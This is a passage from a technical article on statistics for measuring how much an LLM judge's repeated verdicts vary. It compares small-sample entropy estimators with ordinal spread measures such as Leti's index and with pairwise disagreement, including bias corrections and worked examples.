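The *Chao–Shen estimator* tries to allow for unseen categories. Ecologists developed it to measure species diversity from samples that had probably missed some species. It relies on *coverage*, the total probability of the categories that have appeared at least once. If a judge returns one grade with probability 0.97 and all three runs return that grade, the coverage is 0.97.

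Coverage is unknown, but categories that have appeared exactly once provide a clue, since many of them suggest that others are still missing. If $f_1$ is the number of such categories, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Chao and Shen first multiply each observed proportion by $\hat C$, which leaves some probability for the unseen categories. They then divide each category's contribution by the estimated chance that it would appear at least once in $n$ runs. This gives more weight to rare categories, to make up for similar ones that the sample missed. With $q_k = \hat C\, n_k/n$, the estimate is

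$$\hat H_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_{k:\,n_k>0} \frac{q_k \ln q_k}{1 - (1 - q_k)^n}$$

The adjustment hardly changes the estimate for scenario A, which rises from 0.673 to 0.675. Neither verdict appeared only once, so $\hat C = 1$. In scenario C, four grades appeared once each, so $\hat C = 0.6$ and the estimate rises from 1.228 to 1.836. This gives a normalised entropy of 1.14, above the maximum of 1, because the formula allows for unseen grades even though all five grades on the scale have already appeared.

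The estimate is even cruder with three runs. A 2–1 split gives 1.066 nats and unanimous runs still give 0, so the 60/40 judge's average is 0.768, which is now too high instead of too low. If all three runs differ, $\hat C$ is 0 and the formula breaks down. Arora and colleagues avoid this by setting $f_1$ to $n - 1$, but that gives a normalised entropy of 1.53 on the five-grade scale.

Chao–Shen does poorly in these examples but well elsewhere. In Arora and colleagues' simulations with up to 1,000 categories, it most often beat the other methods significantly when data were scarce, and the plug-in estimate was never the best. Archer and colleagues distinguish corrections for a known, finite set of categories from coverage adjustments, which suit cases where the number of categories is unknown or even infinite. A judge with five permitted grades falls under the first kind because its categories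 are known and finite.

### The test with ten samples

Free-text answers belong to the second, because nobody knows in advance how many meanings a model might produce. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning of these answers varies. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested how well this entropy can be estimated from ten answers, using five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Because the true entropy is unknown, they compared each estimate with a reference computed from 100 answers. They also proposed a "hybrid" estimator, which works like Chao–Shen but estimates the number of possible meanings partly from how similar the answers are. The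 mean squared errors for Llama-3.1-8B are typical.

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (several acceptable answers) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the hybrid had the lowest error and Chao–Shen had a lower error than the plug-in estimate. The plug-in errors ranged from 0.09 to 2.04. This is good evidence that ten samples are too few for the plug-in estimate when a question can have many answers. The errors may be larger than reported, because the reference is also a plug-in calculation and is probably somewhat low. McCabe and colleagues defend the reference by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each further batch of ten adds little information.

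The adjustment failed on three POTATO questions. One of the Gemma models gave the same answer almost every time, but a very rare second meaning appeared among the first ten samples. The hybrid then allowed for more unseen meanings and overestimated the entropy by an order of magnitude. A judge that very occasionally departs from its usual grade could cause the same error.

The numbers in the table don't carry over to a judge that picks from a fixed list. With five grades, entropy can't exceed 1.609 nats, which limits how far the estimate can fall short, whereas one POTATO question has 722 possible correct answers. Fixed labels also remove the need to group answers by meaning. If the grouping program treats two answers with the same meaning as different, it counts an extra category and raises the entropy, which is the opposite of the plug-in bias. Even with a fixed list, we don't know how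 many of the permitted grades this judge would ever use on this scenario.

Researchers are still developing entropy estimators for small samples. *SENECA* (2026) proposes one based on the probability of unseen categories and applies it to detecting incorrect LLM answers. Its comparison on insect species uses samples of 10 to 50, so the smallest is still twice the size of a five-run test.

### Starting from a prior

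A Bayesian estimate instead starts with a *prior*, an assumption about which verdict distributions are plausible before any runs. It updates the prior with the observed verdicts and averages the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* gives an example with three labels, in which ten of twelve annotators choose one label and one annotator chooses each of the other two. The plug-in normalised entropy is 0.515, but the Bayesian average with a flat prior is above 0.6.

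This method can give unanimous runs a score above zero, but with so few runs the prior largely determines that score. Suppose three runs return the same grade on the five-grade scale. A flat prior, which has the weight of one imaginary run for each grade, gives a normalised entropy of 0.73. A prior with a tenth of that weight gives 0.19. Archer and colleagues warn that a fixed prior of this kind amounts to a strong assumption about the entropy, which a small sample can't outweigh. The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator reduces the problem by mixing many priors so that all values of the entropy start out about equally plausible.

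The choice of estimator can change a published result. Arora and colleagues repeated a study that used a difference between two entropies to measure how strongly gendered nouns are associated with the adjectives that describe them. In Italian, the association was 20.0% of its possible maximum with plug-in estimates and 11.4% with the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages. A difference in entropy between two groups of scenarios can be distorted in the same way if the bias is larger in one group than in the other.

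### A check with five samples

Zhao (2026) checked whether the bias affected the conclusions of *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*. In that study, a model solved school arithmetic problems step by step. After each step, the program sampled five completions and computed the entropy of their final answers. Zhao looked at whether entropy ever rose from one step to the next. In a first set of 300 problems, the model was right 68.8% of the time when entropy never rose and 46.8% when it did.

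With five samples, the Miller–Madow correction adds 0.1 nats if there are two different answers and 0.4 if all five differ. Among the 79 solutions in which the entropy rose, the smallest rise was 0.12 nats. If the number of different answers changes by at most one between steps, the correction changes by at most 0.1 nats, so Zhao concluded that applying it would not reverse any of these decisions. However, the number of different answers can change by more than one, and the check did not cover the 221 solutions without a rise.

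The conclusion still holds more generally, provided all five completions give a usable answer. Five answers can fall into only seven patterns, listed here in order of increasing entropy: 5, 4–1, 3–2, 3–1–1, 2–2–1, 2–1–1–1 and 1–1–1–1–1. The number of different answers never decreases along this list, so neither does the correction, and it can't change the order of any two patterns.

An evaluator who only wants to rank scenarios can ignore the Miller–Madow correction with five runs per scenario, but with ten it can change the ranking. For example, a 6–4 split has a higher plug-in entropy than an 8–1–1 split (0.673 against 0.639), but after the correction 8–1–1 is higher (0.739 against 0.723).

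Zhao also repeated the analysis with three and ten samples per step. The difference in accuracy between the two groups hardly changed: it was 22.5 percentage points with three samples, 21.9 with five and 21.2 with ten (on only 212 of the problems, because of memory errors). But the proportion of solutions in which the entropy never rose fell from 84% to 74% to 70%, because more samples revealed more rises.

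Zhao's results also suggest that entropy sometimes adds little to modal share. Classifying solutions by falls in modal share instead of rises in entropy gave the same result for 298 of the 300 solutions. With only five answers per step, there are few ways for the two statistics to differ.

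## How should spread be measured when verdicts have an order?

Modal share and entropy can't distinguish scenario A, where the verdicts vary between 2 and 3, from scenario B, where they vary between "no harm" and "critical". Tastle and Tastle (2006) also object, in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, that entropy ignores the order of the categories.

Four common measures of spread use the order of the verdicts. The *range* is the highest verdict minus the lowest. The *interquartile range* is the width of the middle half of the sorted verdicts. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The *mean pairwise distance* is the average number of levels between two verdicts picked at random, with replacement, from the ten runs.

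| Scenario | Range | Interquartile range | Standard deviation | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (six 2s, four 3s) | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| B (six 0s, four 4s) | 4 | 4 | 1.96 | 1.92 |
| C (six 2s, one of each other grade) | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four separate A from B, but the range can't separate B from C because it uses only the two extremes. The interquartile range does worse, giving C a 0, the same as a unanimous judge, because the middle half of the runs are all 2s. It would also give 0 to eight verdicts of "no harm" and two of "critical". With a 7–3 split between those two grades, the result depends on the software. NumPy's default method interpolates and gives 3, while taking the medians of the lower and upper halves gives 4.

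### What the measures assume about the gaps

A severity scale guarantees only that a 3 is worse than a 2. All four measures subtract one grade from another, so they treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Those steps may be far from equal if 1 means mildly unhelpful advice and 4 means advice that could kill someone. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by reporting the lowest and highest verdicts ("between 2 and 4") rather than the difference between them, but this doesn't give a single number to average or compare.

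The standard deviation also squares each verdict's distance from the mean, so one verdict two levels away counts as much as four verdicts one level away. Ruedin (2023) notes in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* that several researchers have questioned whether standard deviations suit rating scales.

Because the standard deviation squares distances, it can disagree with the mean pairwise distance about which scenario is less stable. For example, if one scenario gets nine 2s and one 4 over ten runs, and another gets five 2s and five 3s, the standard deviation is higher for the first (0.60 against 0.50), but the mean pairwise distance is higher for the second (0.50 against 0.36). The standard deviation suits an evaluator who is mainly concerned with rare, large jumps. The mean pairwise distance is easier to explain, since it is the number of levels by which two runs differ on average.

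### Leti's index

The Italian statistician Giuseppe Leti proposed a measure of spread that needs only *cumulative proportions*. If $F_k$ is the proportion of verdicts at level $k$ or below, the index is

$$D = 2\sum_{k=0}^{K-2} F_k(1 - F_k)$$

For scenario A, no verdicts are at level 1 or below, six in ten are at level 2 or below, and all are at level 3 or below. Only $F_2 = 0.6$ contributes, so $D = 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. For scenario B, the cumulative proportion is 0.6 at all four levels from 0 to 3, so $D$ is four times as large, or 1.92. For scenario C, the cumulative proportions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and $D = 2(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09) = 1.00$.

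These are the mean pairwise distances in the table, and the match is exact for any set of verdicts. Think of the scale as five grades with four boundaries between them. The distance between two verdicts is the number of boundaries that separate them: a 1 and a 3 are two levels apart because the boundaries above 1 and above 2 both lie between them. The boundary above level $k$ separates two independent runs if one falls at or below $k$ and the other falls above it. This happens with probability $F_k(1-F_k)$ for each of the two possible orders, or $2F_k(1-F_k)$ in total. Adding up the boundaries gives the average distance:

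$$E|X - Y| = \sum_{k=0}^{K-2} 2F_k(1 - F_k) = D$$

$D$ is highest when half the verdicts are at each end of the scale. Two independent runs then differ by $K-1$ levels half the time and agree the other half, so $D = (K-1)/2$. Dividing by this maximum gives the *ordinal spread*, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$d = \frac{2D}{K-1}$$

The ordinal spread is 0.24 for scenario A, 0.96 for B and 0.50 for C.

Bove, Conti and Marella (2019), in *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement*, use Leti's index to measure how closely raters agree on the same items. They chose it partly because some traditional agreement measures come out low when nearly all the items deserve the same grade, even if the raters hardly disagree. The index avoids this because it can be calculated from one item's ratings alone. Bove and Marella (2021), in *Interrater Absolute Agreement for Ordinal Rating Scales*, also recommend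 an index that gives a figure for each case as well as for the whole group. An evaluator with ten runs on one scenario needs the figure for that single case.

The formula contains no subtraction of grades, which can make it look free of assumptions about gaps. It isn't, because it gives every boundary the same weight. If some steps matter more than others, the evaluator can multiply each term by a gap size $g_k$ chosen in advance:

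$$D_g = 2\sum_{k=0}^{K-2} g_k F_k(1 - F_k)$$

Suppose the step from 3 to 4 counts as three ordinary steps. A 5–5 split between 3 and 4 then has a $D_g$ of 1.5, and one between 0 and 2 has a $D_g$ of 1.0. With equal gaps, the values are 0.5 and 1.0, so the larger gap reverses the ranking. Few evaluators could defend an exact figure such as three, but they can try a few plausible values and check whether the same scenarios remain the least stable.

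Refusals are a problem for any ordinal measure because they have no position on the scale from 0 to 4. It is probably best to calculate the spread from the usable runs and report the proportion of unusable runs next to it.

### Why the sample value is too low

When $D$ comes from the observed proportions, it is too low on average, like entropy. Bove and colleagues give the size of the error exactly:

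$$E[\hat D] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,D$$

The sample value is too low on average because the formula pairs each run with every run, including itself. Ten runs make 100 ordered pairs, and ten of these pair a run with itself at a distance of 0. Those ten pairs lower the average without measuring any variation in the judge's verdicts. The other 90 pairs each compare two independent verdicts, so their mean distance is correct on average. The sample value is therefore 90% of the true value on average with ten runs, 80% with five and 67% with three.

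Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ removes the bias completely. This is possible because $D$, unlike modal share and entropy, is a polynomial in the $p_k$ that contains only products of two probabilities. The factor is the same for every judge, so the bias can't change the ranking of scenarios if they all have the same number of runs. After the correction, an average from a three-run study can be compared directly with one from a ten-run study.

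The standard deviation doesn't have this advantage. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance correct on average, but its square root is still too low on average. For a judge that splits 60/40 between neighbouring grades, the true standard deviation is 0.49 and the three-run average is 0.42. The result also depends on the software, because NumPy divides by $n$ by default and R divides by $n-1$. A 2–1 split between neighbouring grades gives 0.47 in NumPy and 0.58 in R.

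The correction raises Scenario B's ordinal spread from 0.96 to 1.07, above the supposed maximum of 1. A judge that splits evenly between the two ends of the scale produces matching verdicts in half of all independent pairs. But when ten runs happen to split 5–5, only 20 of the 45 pairs of different runs match, or 44%, so the observed pairs are further apart on average than the judge's verdicts can be in the long run. The highest possible corrected value is 1.11 with ten runs, 1.20 with five and 1.33 with three.

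Capping these values at 1 before averaging brings the bias back. Consider a judge that returns "no harm" with probability 0.6 and "critical" with probability 0.4. Three runs give a corrected spread of 0 when all the verdicts agree (28% of the time) and 1.33 otherwise. The average is 0.96, the correct value. Capping at 1 would lower it to 0.72.

### How much the estimate varies

An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single scenario. Bove and colleagues give a variance formula that depends on the number of runs and on three properties of the verdict distribution: the ordinary variance of the grades, the square of the true $D$, and the average product of the distances from one run to two others. For the corrected ordinal spread, the formula gives these standard deviations for judges whose true probabilities match the proportions in scenarios A, B and C.

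| Judge | True ordinal spread | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 on neighbouring grades (A) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 on opposite ends (B) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 on the middle grade, 0.1 on each other (C) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Three runs are not enough to rank even the first two judges reliably. The second judge gives three matching verdicts 28% of the time, and the first gives mixed verdicts 72% of the time. In about 20% of comparisons ($0.28 \times 0.72$), the judge that swings between "no harm" and "critical" would therefore appear more stable. With ten runs, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

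In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the three properties from the same runs. Bove and colleagues test intervals based on a large-sample approximation and bootstrap intervals, but both have zero width when the runs are unanimous, as bootstrap intervals for modal share do.

Ruedin's software offers a partial workaround. It treats a small share of the verdicts, 1% by default, as possibly wrong by one level, moves some of them at random and recalculates the measure 500 times. The resulting uncertainty reflects the evaluator's assumed error rate, not the judge's behaviour.

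Bove and colleagues treat both the raters and the rated items as random samples, and assume that all the ratings are independent and come from one distribution. A single scenario requires only that the runs, which take the place of raters, are independent and that the judge's probabilities stay the same throughout. The assumption that all items share one distribution matters only when pooling scenarios, and it would be unrealistic for a test set that contains both a recipe and a transcript about painkiller doses. The average of the corrected spread over scenarios is unbiased even without this assumption, and the variation between scenarios gives an estimate of the average's uncertainty.

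### Why the range grows with the number of runs

The range is also too low on average, but no simple factor can correct it. Suppose a judge returns a 2 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. The observed range is 2 if both grades appear and 0 if only one does, so its expected value is

$$2\,(1 - 0.9^n - 0.1^n)$$

The average gap between the highest and lowest grades is 0.54 with three runs, 0.82 with five and 1.30 with ten. With 50 runs it is 1.99, almost the full distance between the judge's two grades. The same judge would therefore appear more than twice as erratic in a ten-run test as in a three-run test. The corrected estimate of ordinal spread averages 0.18, the true value, whatever the number of runs.

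The range also gives a grade that appears once in 50 runs the same weight as one that appears 25 times. The highest and lowest verdicts are still worth reporting, because a single "critical" may be a good reason to read the transcript. But ranges are comparable only between scenarios with the same number of runs.

### The share of runs that would trigger action

An evaluator often cares about one boundary more than the others. A company might send every transcript graded 3 or above to a human reviewer. The *threshold share* is the proportion of runs at or above such a threshold $t$:

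$$T_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \ge t} n_k = 1 - F_{t-1}$$

| Scenario | 1 or above | 2 or above | 3 or above | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 3, four runs in ten would send the transcript to a reviewer in both scenario A and scenario B, so the decision is equally unstable in each despite their different ordinal spreads. With a threshold of 2, every run on A leads to the same action even though the verdicts vary, while the action on B is as unpredictable as before.

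The chance that two independent runs fall on opposite sides of a threshold is $2T_t(1-T_t)$, where $T_t$ is the threshold share. Leti's index of ordinal spread adds up this chance over all four possible thresholds, while the threshold share covers only the one that leads to action.

The share of runs that reach a chosen threshold is more reliable with few runs than most of the other statistics. It is a proportion, so it is unbiased, and it requires no assumption about the gaps between verdicts. Standard intervals for a proportion, such as the Wilson interval, work even when the runs are unanimous. If none of ten runs reaches the threshold, the 95% Wilson interval extends from 0 to 28%. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the verdicts, because someone who has seen them can usually find a threshold that makes the judge look steady.

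The threshold share can't replace ordinal spread, because it doesn't measure variation that stays on one side of the threshold. With a threshold of 3, a judge that alternates between 0 and 2 has the same share, 0, as a judge that always returns 2.

### Other ordinal measures

*Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales* (van der Eijk, 2001) proposed a coefficient that is 1 when all verdicts agree, 0 when they are spread evenly over the scale, and −1 when half are at each end. The calculation first splits the counts into layers in which every occupied grade has the same count. Scenario B has one layer with four runs at each end of the scale, and another with the two remaining "no harm" verdicts.

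Each layer then gets a score. If its $S$ occupied grades are next to each other, the score is $1 - (S-1)/(K-1)$. If there are gaps between them, this value is multiplied by a factor $U$, which Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, gives as

$$U = \frac{(K-2)\,T_U - (K-1)\,T_{DU}}{(K-2)(T_U + T_{DU})}$$

$U$ depends on the sets of three grades in which exactly two are occupied. $T_U$ counts the sets whose empty grade is at one end, and $T_{DU}$ counts those whose empty grade is in the middle. In scenario B's first layer, all three such sets have an empty middle grade, so $U = -4/3$ and the layer's score is $-4/3 \times 3/4 = -1$. The second layer's score is 1. Weighting the two scores by the number of runs in each layer, eight and two, gives a coefficient of −0.6. The coefficient is 0.8 for scenario A and 0.5 for scenario C. Ruedin's package converts the coefficient $a$ to a polarisation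 score, $(1-a)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1 like ordinal spread.

William Tastle and Mark Wierman instead adapted entropy to ordered scales. Their measure of *dissention* replaces the surprise of each verdict with a penalty that grows with its distance from the mean grade $\mu$:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2\!\left(1 - \frac{|k - \mu|}{K-1}\right)$$

The measure uses a mean, so it assumes that adjacent verdicts are equally far apart. The table compares the uncorrected measures on scenarios A, B and C and on two other patterns of ten runs.

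| Runs per grade, 0 to 4 | Ordinal spread | Van der Eijk polarisation | Tastle–Wierman dissention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 6, 4, 0 (A) | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 (C) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0, 4 (B) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 5, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

All three measures rank A, C and B in the same order, but they rank the last two rows differently. Ordinal spread is slightly higher for the even pattern, where two runs differ by 1.6 levels on average, than for the split between 0 and 3, where they differ by 1.5. Van der Eijk's measure is higher for the split because the grades in the middle are empty. The Tastle–Wierman measure is also higher for the split, because every verdict is 1.5 levels from the mean, compared with an average of 1.2 in the even pattern. Ordinal spread is the best of the three for judging how far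 a second run might land from the first, though one of the others may be preferable for finding scenarios with two competing readings.

*Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on every way of distributing 100 people over five levels, about 2.3 million patterns after removing mirror images. The Tastle–Wierman measure ranked the patterns in almost the same order as the variance did. Their Kendall correlation was 0.916, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. So for most purposes, the logarithm in the Tastle–Wierman measure makes little difference to the ranking.

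Aranda and colleagues also used ratings from an earlier study in which 60 researchers judged how polarised 15 distributions looked. The average distance from the median, a close relative of Leti's index, correlated at 0.77 with the experts' ranking, and van der Eijk's measure at 0.67. The best version of the paper's own measure reached 0.89, but the team had tuned its settings to fit the same 15 distributions. The results are weak evidence about LLM judges because the experts were rating how divided a population was, which differs from how unreliable a verdict is.

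Ordinal spread has a clearer advantage over the Tastle–Wierman and van der Eijk measures when there are few runs, because no correction removes either measure's bias for every judge. When verdicts are split between the two ends of the scale, the Tastle–Wierman measure equals entropy in bits and van der Eijk's depends on the size of the smaller group, and neither is a polynomial in the probabilities, which such a correction would require.

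Both measures also go wrong if the software isn't given the full scale. The formula in the documentation for Stan, a statistics platform, divides by the maximum minus the minimum, which must mean the ends of the scale, not the extremes of the observed runs. With the observed extremes, scenario A would score 0.97, the same as B. Ruedin gives a similar warning about tables of counts, which often leave out empty categories. Without those categories, scenario B's counts would be 6 and 4, as if "no harm" and "critical" were neighbouring grades.

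## When do the three statistics disagree, and is there a simpler alternative?

If a judge can return only two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the three statistics can't disagree about which of two scenarios is less stable. The whole verdict distribution follows from one probability $p$, the chance of "unsafe", and so do all three statistics:

$$M = \max(p,\,1-p), \qquad H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{\ln 2}, \qquad d = 4p(1-p)$$

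Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ changes none of them, so anyone who knows the modal share can work out the other two.

| Modal share | Normalised entropy | Ordinal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting all three statistics for a two-label scenario therefore adds nothing to reporting one. Averages over many such scenarios can disagree, though, because the statistics change at different rates. Suppose one judge is unanimous on half of its scenarios and splits 50/50 on the rest, while another splits 80/20 on every scenario. The first judge looks less steady by mean modal share (0.75 against 0.8) but steadier by mean entropy (0.5 against 0.722). Listing the modal share for each scenario would show how the judges differ, and both averages can be calculated from that list.

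### How much entropy can vary at one modal share

With more than two categories, modal share no longer fixes the entropy, but it does limit it. Think of a verdict as the answer to two questions: is it the commonest one, and if not, which of the others is it? The entropies of the two answers add up:

$$H = h(M) + (1-M)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(M) = -M\ln M-(1-M)\ln(1-M)$$

$H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the minority verdicts among themselves. It can't exceed $\ln(K-1)$, which it reaches when all the other categories are equally common, so

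$$H_{\max} = h(M) + (1-M)\ln(K-1)$$

For the lower limit, note that moving probability from a rarer verdict to a commoner one always reduces entropy. The minimum therefore packs the probability into as few categories as possible, none of them larger than $M$. That gives $s = \lfloor 1/M \rfloor$ categories of size $M$ and one with whatever remains, $r = 1 - sM$:

$$H_{\min} = -sM\ln M - r\ln r$$

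(If $r$ is 0, the last term is 0.) Above a modal share of 0.5, a single category can hold all the minority verdicts, so the minimum is $h(M)$. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) proves both limits for a wider family of entropies and shows that some distribution reaches each of them. On the five-grade scale, the limits on normalised entropy are as follows.

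| Modal share | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.655 | 0.935 |
| 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.861 |
| 0.6 | 0.418 | 0.763 |
| 0.7 | 0.380 | 0.638 |
| 0.8 | 0.311 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.288 |

Scenarios A and C have the lowest and highest normalised entropy possible at a modal share of 0.6, because A's minority verdicts all fall in one grade and C's are spread one to each remaining grade.

Entropy and modal share can rank two scenarios in opposite orders when the entropy ranges for their modal shares overlap. A scenario with a modal share of 0.9 always has less entropy than one at 0.8 or lower, but the ranges for 0.7 and 0.8 overlap, so the order can reverse even with ten runs. For example, an 8–1–1 split has a higher modal share than a 7–3 split but also a higher normalised entropy (0.397 against 0.380). The range is widest at a modal share of 0.5, where the highest possible entropy is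 twice the lowest.

### Three answers to "which is least stable?"

Replace scenario A with a scenario that gets five 2s and five 3s, and each statistic picks a different scenario as the least stable.

| Ten runs | Modal share | Normalised entropy | Ordinal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 2s, five 3s | **0.5** | 0.431 | 0.25 |
| C (six 2s, one of each other grade) | 0.6 | **0.763** | 0.50 |
| B (six 0s, four 4s) | 0.6 | 0.418 | **0.96** |

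The three statistics measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Modal share estimates how likely the reported verdict is to come up again. Sason and Verdú interpret one minus the largest probability as the smallest achievable chance of guessing an outcome wrongly, so the judge's next verdict is hardest to guess for the even split.

Entropy measures how many grades the verdicts are effectively divided among. Expressed as a number of equally likely grades, it is 2 for the even split, 3.4 for C and just under 2 for B. This may help someone revising the grading instructions, because verdicts split between two grades suggest that the boundary between them is unclear, while verdicts scattered over all five suggest a less specific problem.

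Ordinal spread measures how far apart the verdicts are. Two verdicts drawn independently from those observed differ by half a grade on average for the even split and by almost two grades for B. If a high grade leads to a blocked account or a call to a human reviewer, B is the more worrying scenario, even though its most common verdict is slightly more dependable than the even split's.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

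A simpler statistic takes every pair of different runs and counts how many of the pairs disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and in scenario A 24 of them consist of a 2 and a 3, so the *pairwise disagreement* is 24/45, or 0.533. In general:

$$\hat Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The fraction is the share of pairs of runs that have the same verdict. Each of the $n_k$ runs in category $k$ matches $n_k - 1$ of the other $n-1$ runs. Ayyagari calls this statistic the "per-item flip rate" and leaves out items with fewer than two usable runs, since a single run makes no pairs.

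Its true value is the chance that two fresh runs would disagree, $Q = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. In *Uncertainty relations in terms of generalized entropies derived from information diagrams*, Rastegin (2023) calls the sum of squares the index of coincidence and mentions its use in cryptography, where it describes the letter frequencies in a coded message.

Unlike modal share and entropy, pairwise disagreement is correct on average for any number of runs from two upwards. Any two different runs both return category $k$ with probability $p_k^2$, so they disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is $Q$. The statistic is an average over pairs, each with expected value $Q$, so its own expected value is $Q$. This holds even though the pairs share runs, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent.

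For the 60/40 judge, the true pairwise disagreement is $1 - 0.36 - 0.16 = 0.48$. Three runs all agree 28% of the time, giving a disagreement of 0, and split two to one 72% of the time, giving $\tfrac{2}{3}$ because two of the three pairs disagree. The average is $0.72 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.48$, which matches the true value. With three runs of the same judge, modal share was too high by 0.16 on average and entropy was about a third too low.

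Evaluators can therefore compare averages from a three-run study and a ten-run study directly. Ayyagari splits the mean flip rate into two factors: the share of scenarios on which the verdict ever changed, and the mean disagreement on those scenarios. If a judge splits 60/40 on every scenario, the verdict would change on 72% of scenarios over three runs, with a mean disagreement of 0.67. Over ten runs, it would change on 99%, with a mean disagreement of 0.48. The product is 0.48 in both cases, but each factor depends on $n$, and Ayyagari warns that such profiles are comparable only at equal numbers of runs.

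Pairwise disagreement also provides a floor for entropy. Rastegin reports a result of Harremoës and Topsøe that implies, for every verdict distribution,

$$H \;\ge\; 2\ln 2 \times Q \approx 1.386\,Q$$

Because the right-hand side is a multiple of $Q$, an evaluator can estimate this floor without bias from as few as two runs. For the 60/40 judge the floor is 0.665 nats, very close to the true entropy of 0.673, whereas the plug-in estimate from three runs averages 0.458. For a judge with the probabilities of scenario C it is 0.832, well short of the true 1.228 but closer than the plug-in average of 0.607. With three runs, the floor is always less biased than the plug-in estimate as a measure of the true entropy. This helps with averages over many scenarios, but the estimate can still mislead for a single scenario, where a two-to-one split would give 0.924 nats, more than the entropy of two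 equally likely verdicts.

### What it costs

Pairwise disagreement has the same weakness. Three runs can only give 0, 2/3 or 1. For the 60/40 judge, the true value is 0.48, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.30 with three runs, 0.18 with five and 0.09 with ten. A three-run estimate for one scenario is therefore close to worthless. But averaging the estimates over 400 such scenarios reduces the standard error to 0.015, and the average is centred on the true value.

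Pairwise disagreement is also less sensitive than entropy to the number of rare alternatives. Rastegin derives the limits on the index of coincidence for a given largest probability. Under these limits, a modal share of 0.6 on five grades means the true pairwise disagreement is between 0.48 and 0.60, while normalised entropy can range from 0.418 to 0.763. The two statistics can rank scenarios in opposite orders. A 7–1–1–1 split has more entropy than a 5–5 split (0.584 against 0.431 after normalisation), but slightly fewer of its pairs disagree (0.533 against 0.556). Pairwise disagreement squares the probabilities, so a verdict that turns up once in ten runs counts for very little. That seems reasonable if the question is whether a second run would change the answer, but the counts are better for finding rare verdicts.

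The larger drawback is that the statistic ignores order. Scenarios A and B both score 0.533. In Ayyagari's comparisons between two models' answers, a change from a win to a tie counts as much as a change from a win to a loss, and he says that the metric records whether the verdict changed, not by how much.

### Weighting the pairs by distance

The remedy is to count each pair by the number of grades between its two verdicts instead of counting every disagreement as 1. If $x_i$ is the grade from run $i$, dividing the average distance by $(K-1)/2$ gives

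$$\hat d^{*} = \frac{2}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} |x_i - x_j|$$

This is the corrected ordinal spread, because not pairing any run with itself has the same effect as multiplying by $n/(n-1)$. In scenario A, 24 of the 45 pairs are one grade apart, so the mean distance is 0.533 and the corrected spread is half that, 0.27. In scenario B, the same number of pairs are four grades apart, so the corrected spread is four times as large.

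With only two labels, every disagreement has a distance of 1, and the corrected spread is exactly twice the pairwise disagreement. Both statistics are averages over pairs of runs, but they use different distances. An evaluator who reports both can see how often a second run would change the verdict and how far the verdict would move.

### Kappa and alpha describe a whole dataset

Researchers who compare human raters usually report *Fleiss' kappa* or *Krippendorff's alpha* instead. Both start from pairwise disagreement, but they average it over every scenario and compare the result with the disagreement expected by chance. When each scenario has the same number of runs, alpha for unordered categories is

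$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\bar Q}{Q_{\text{all}}}$$

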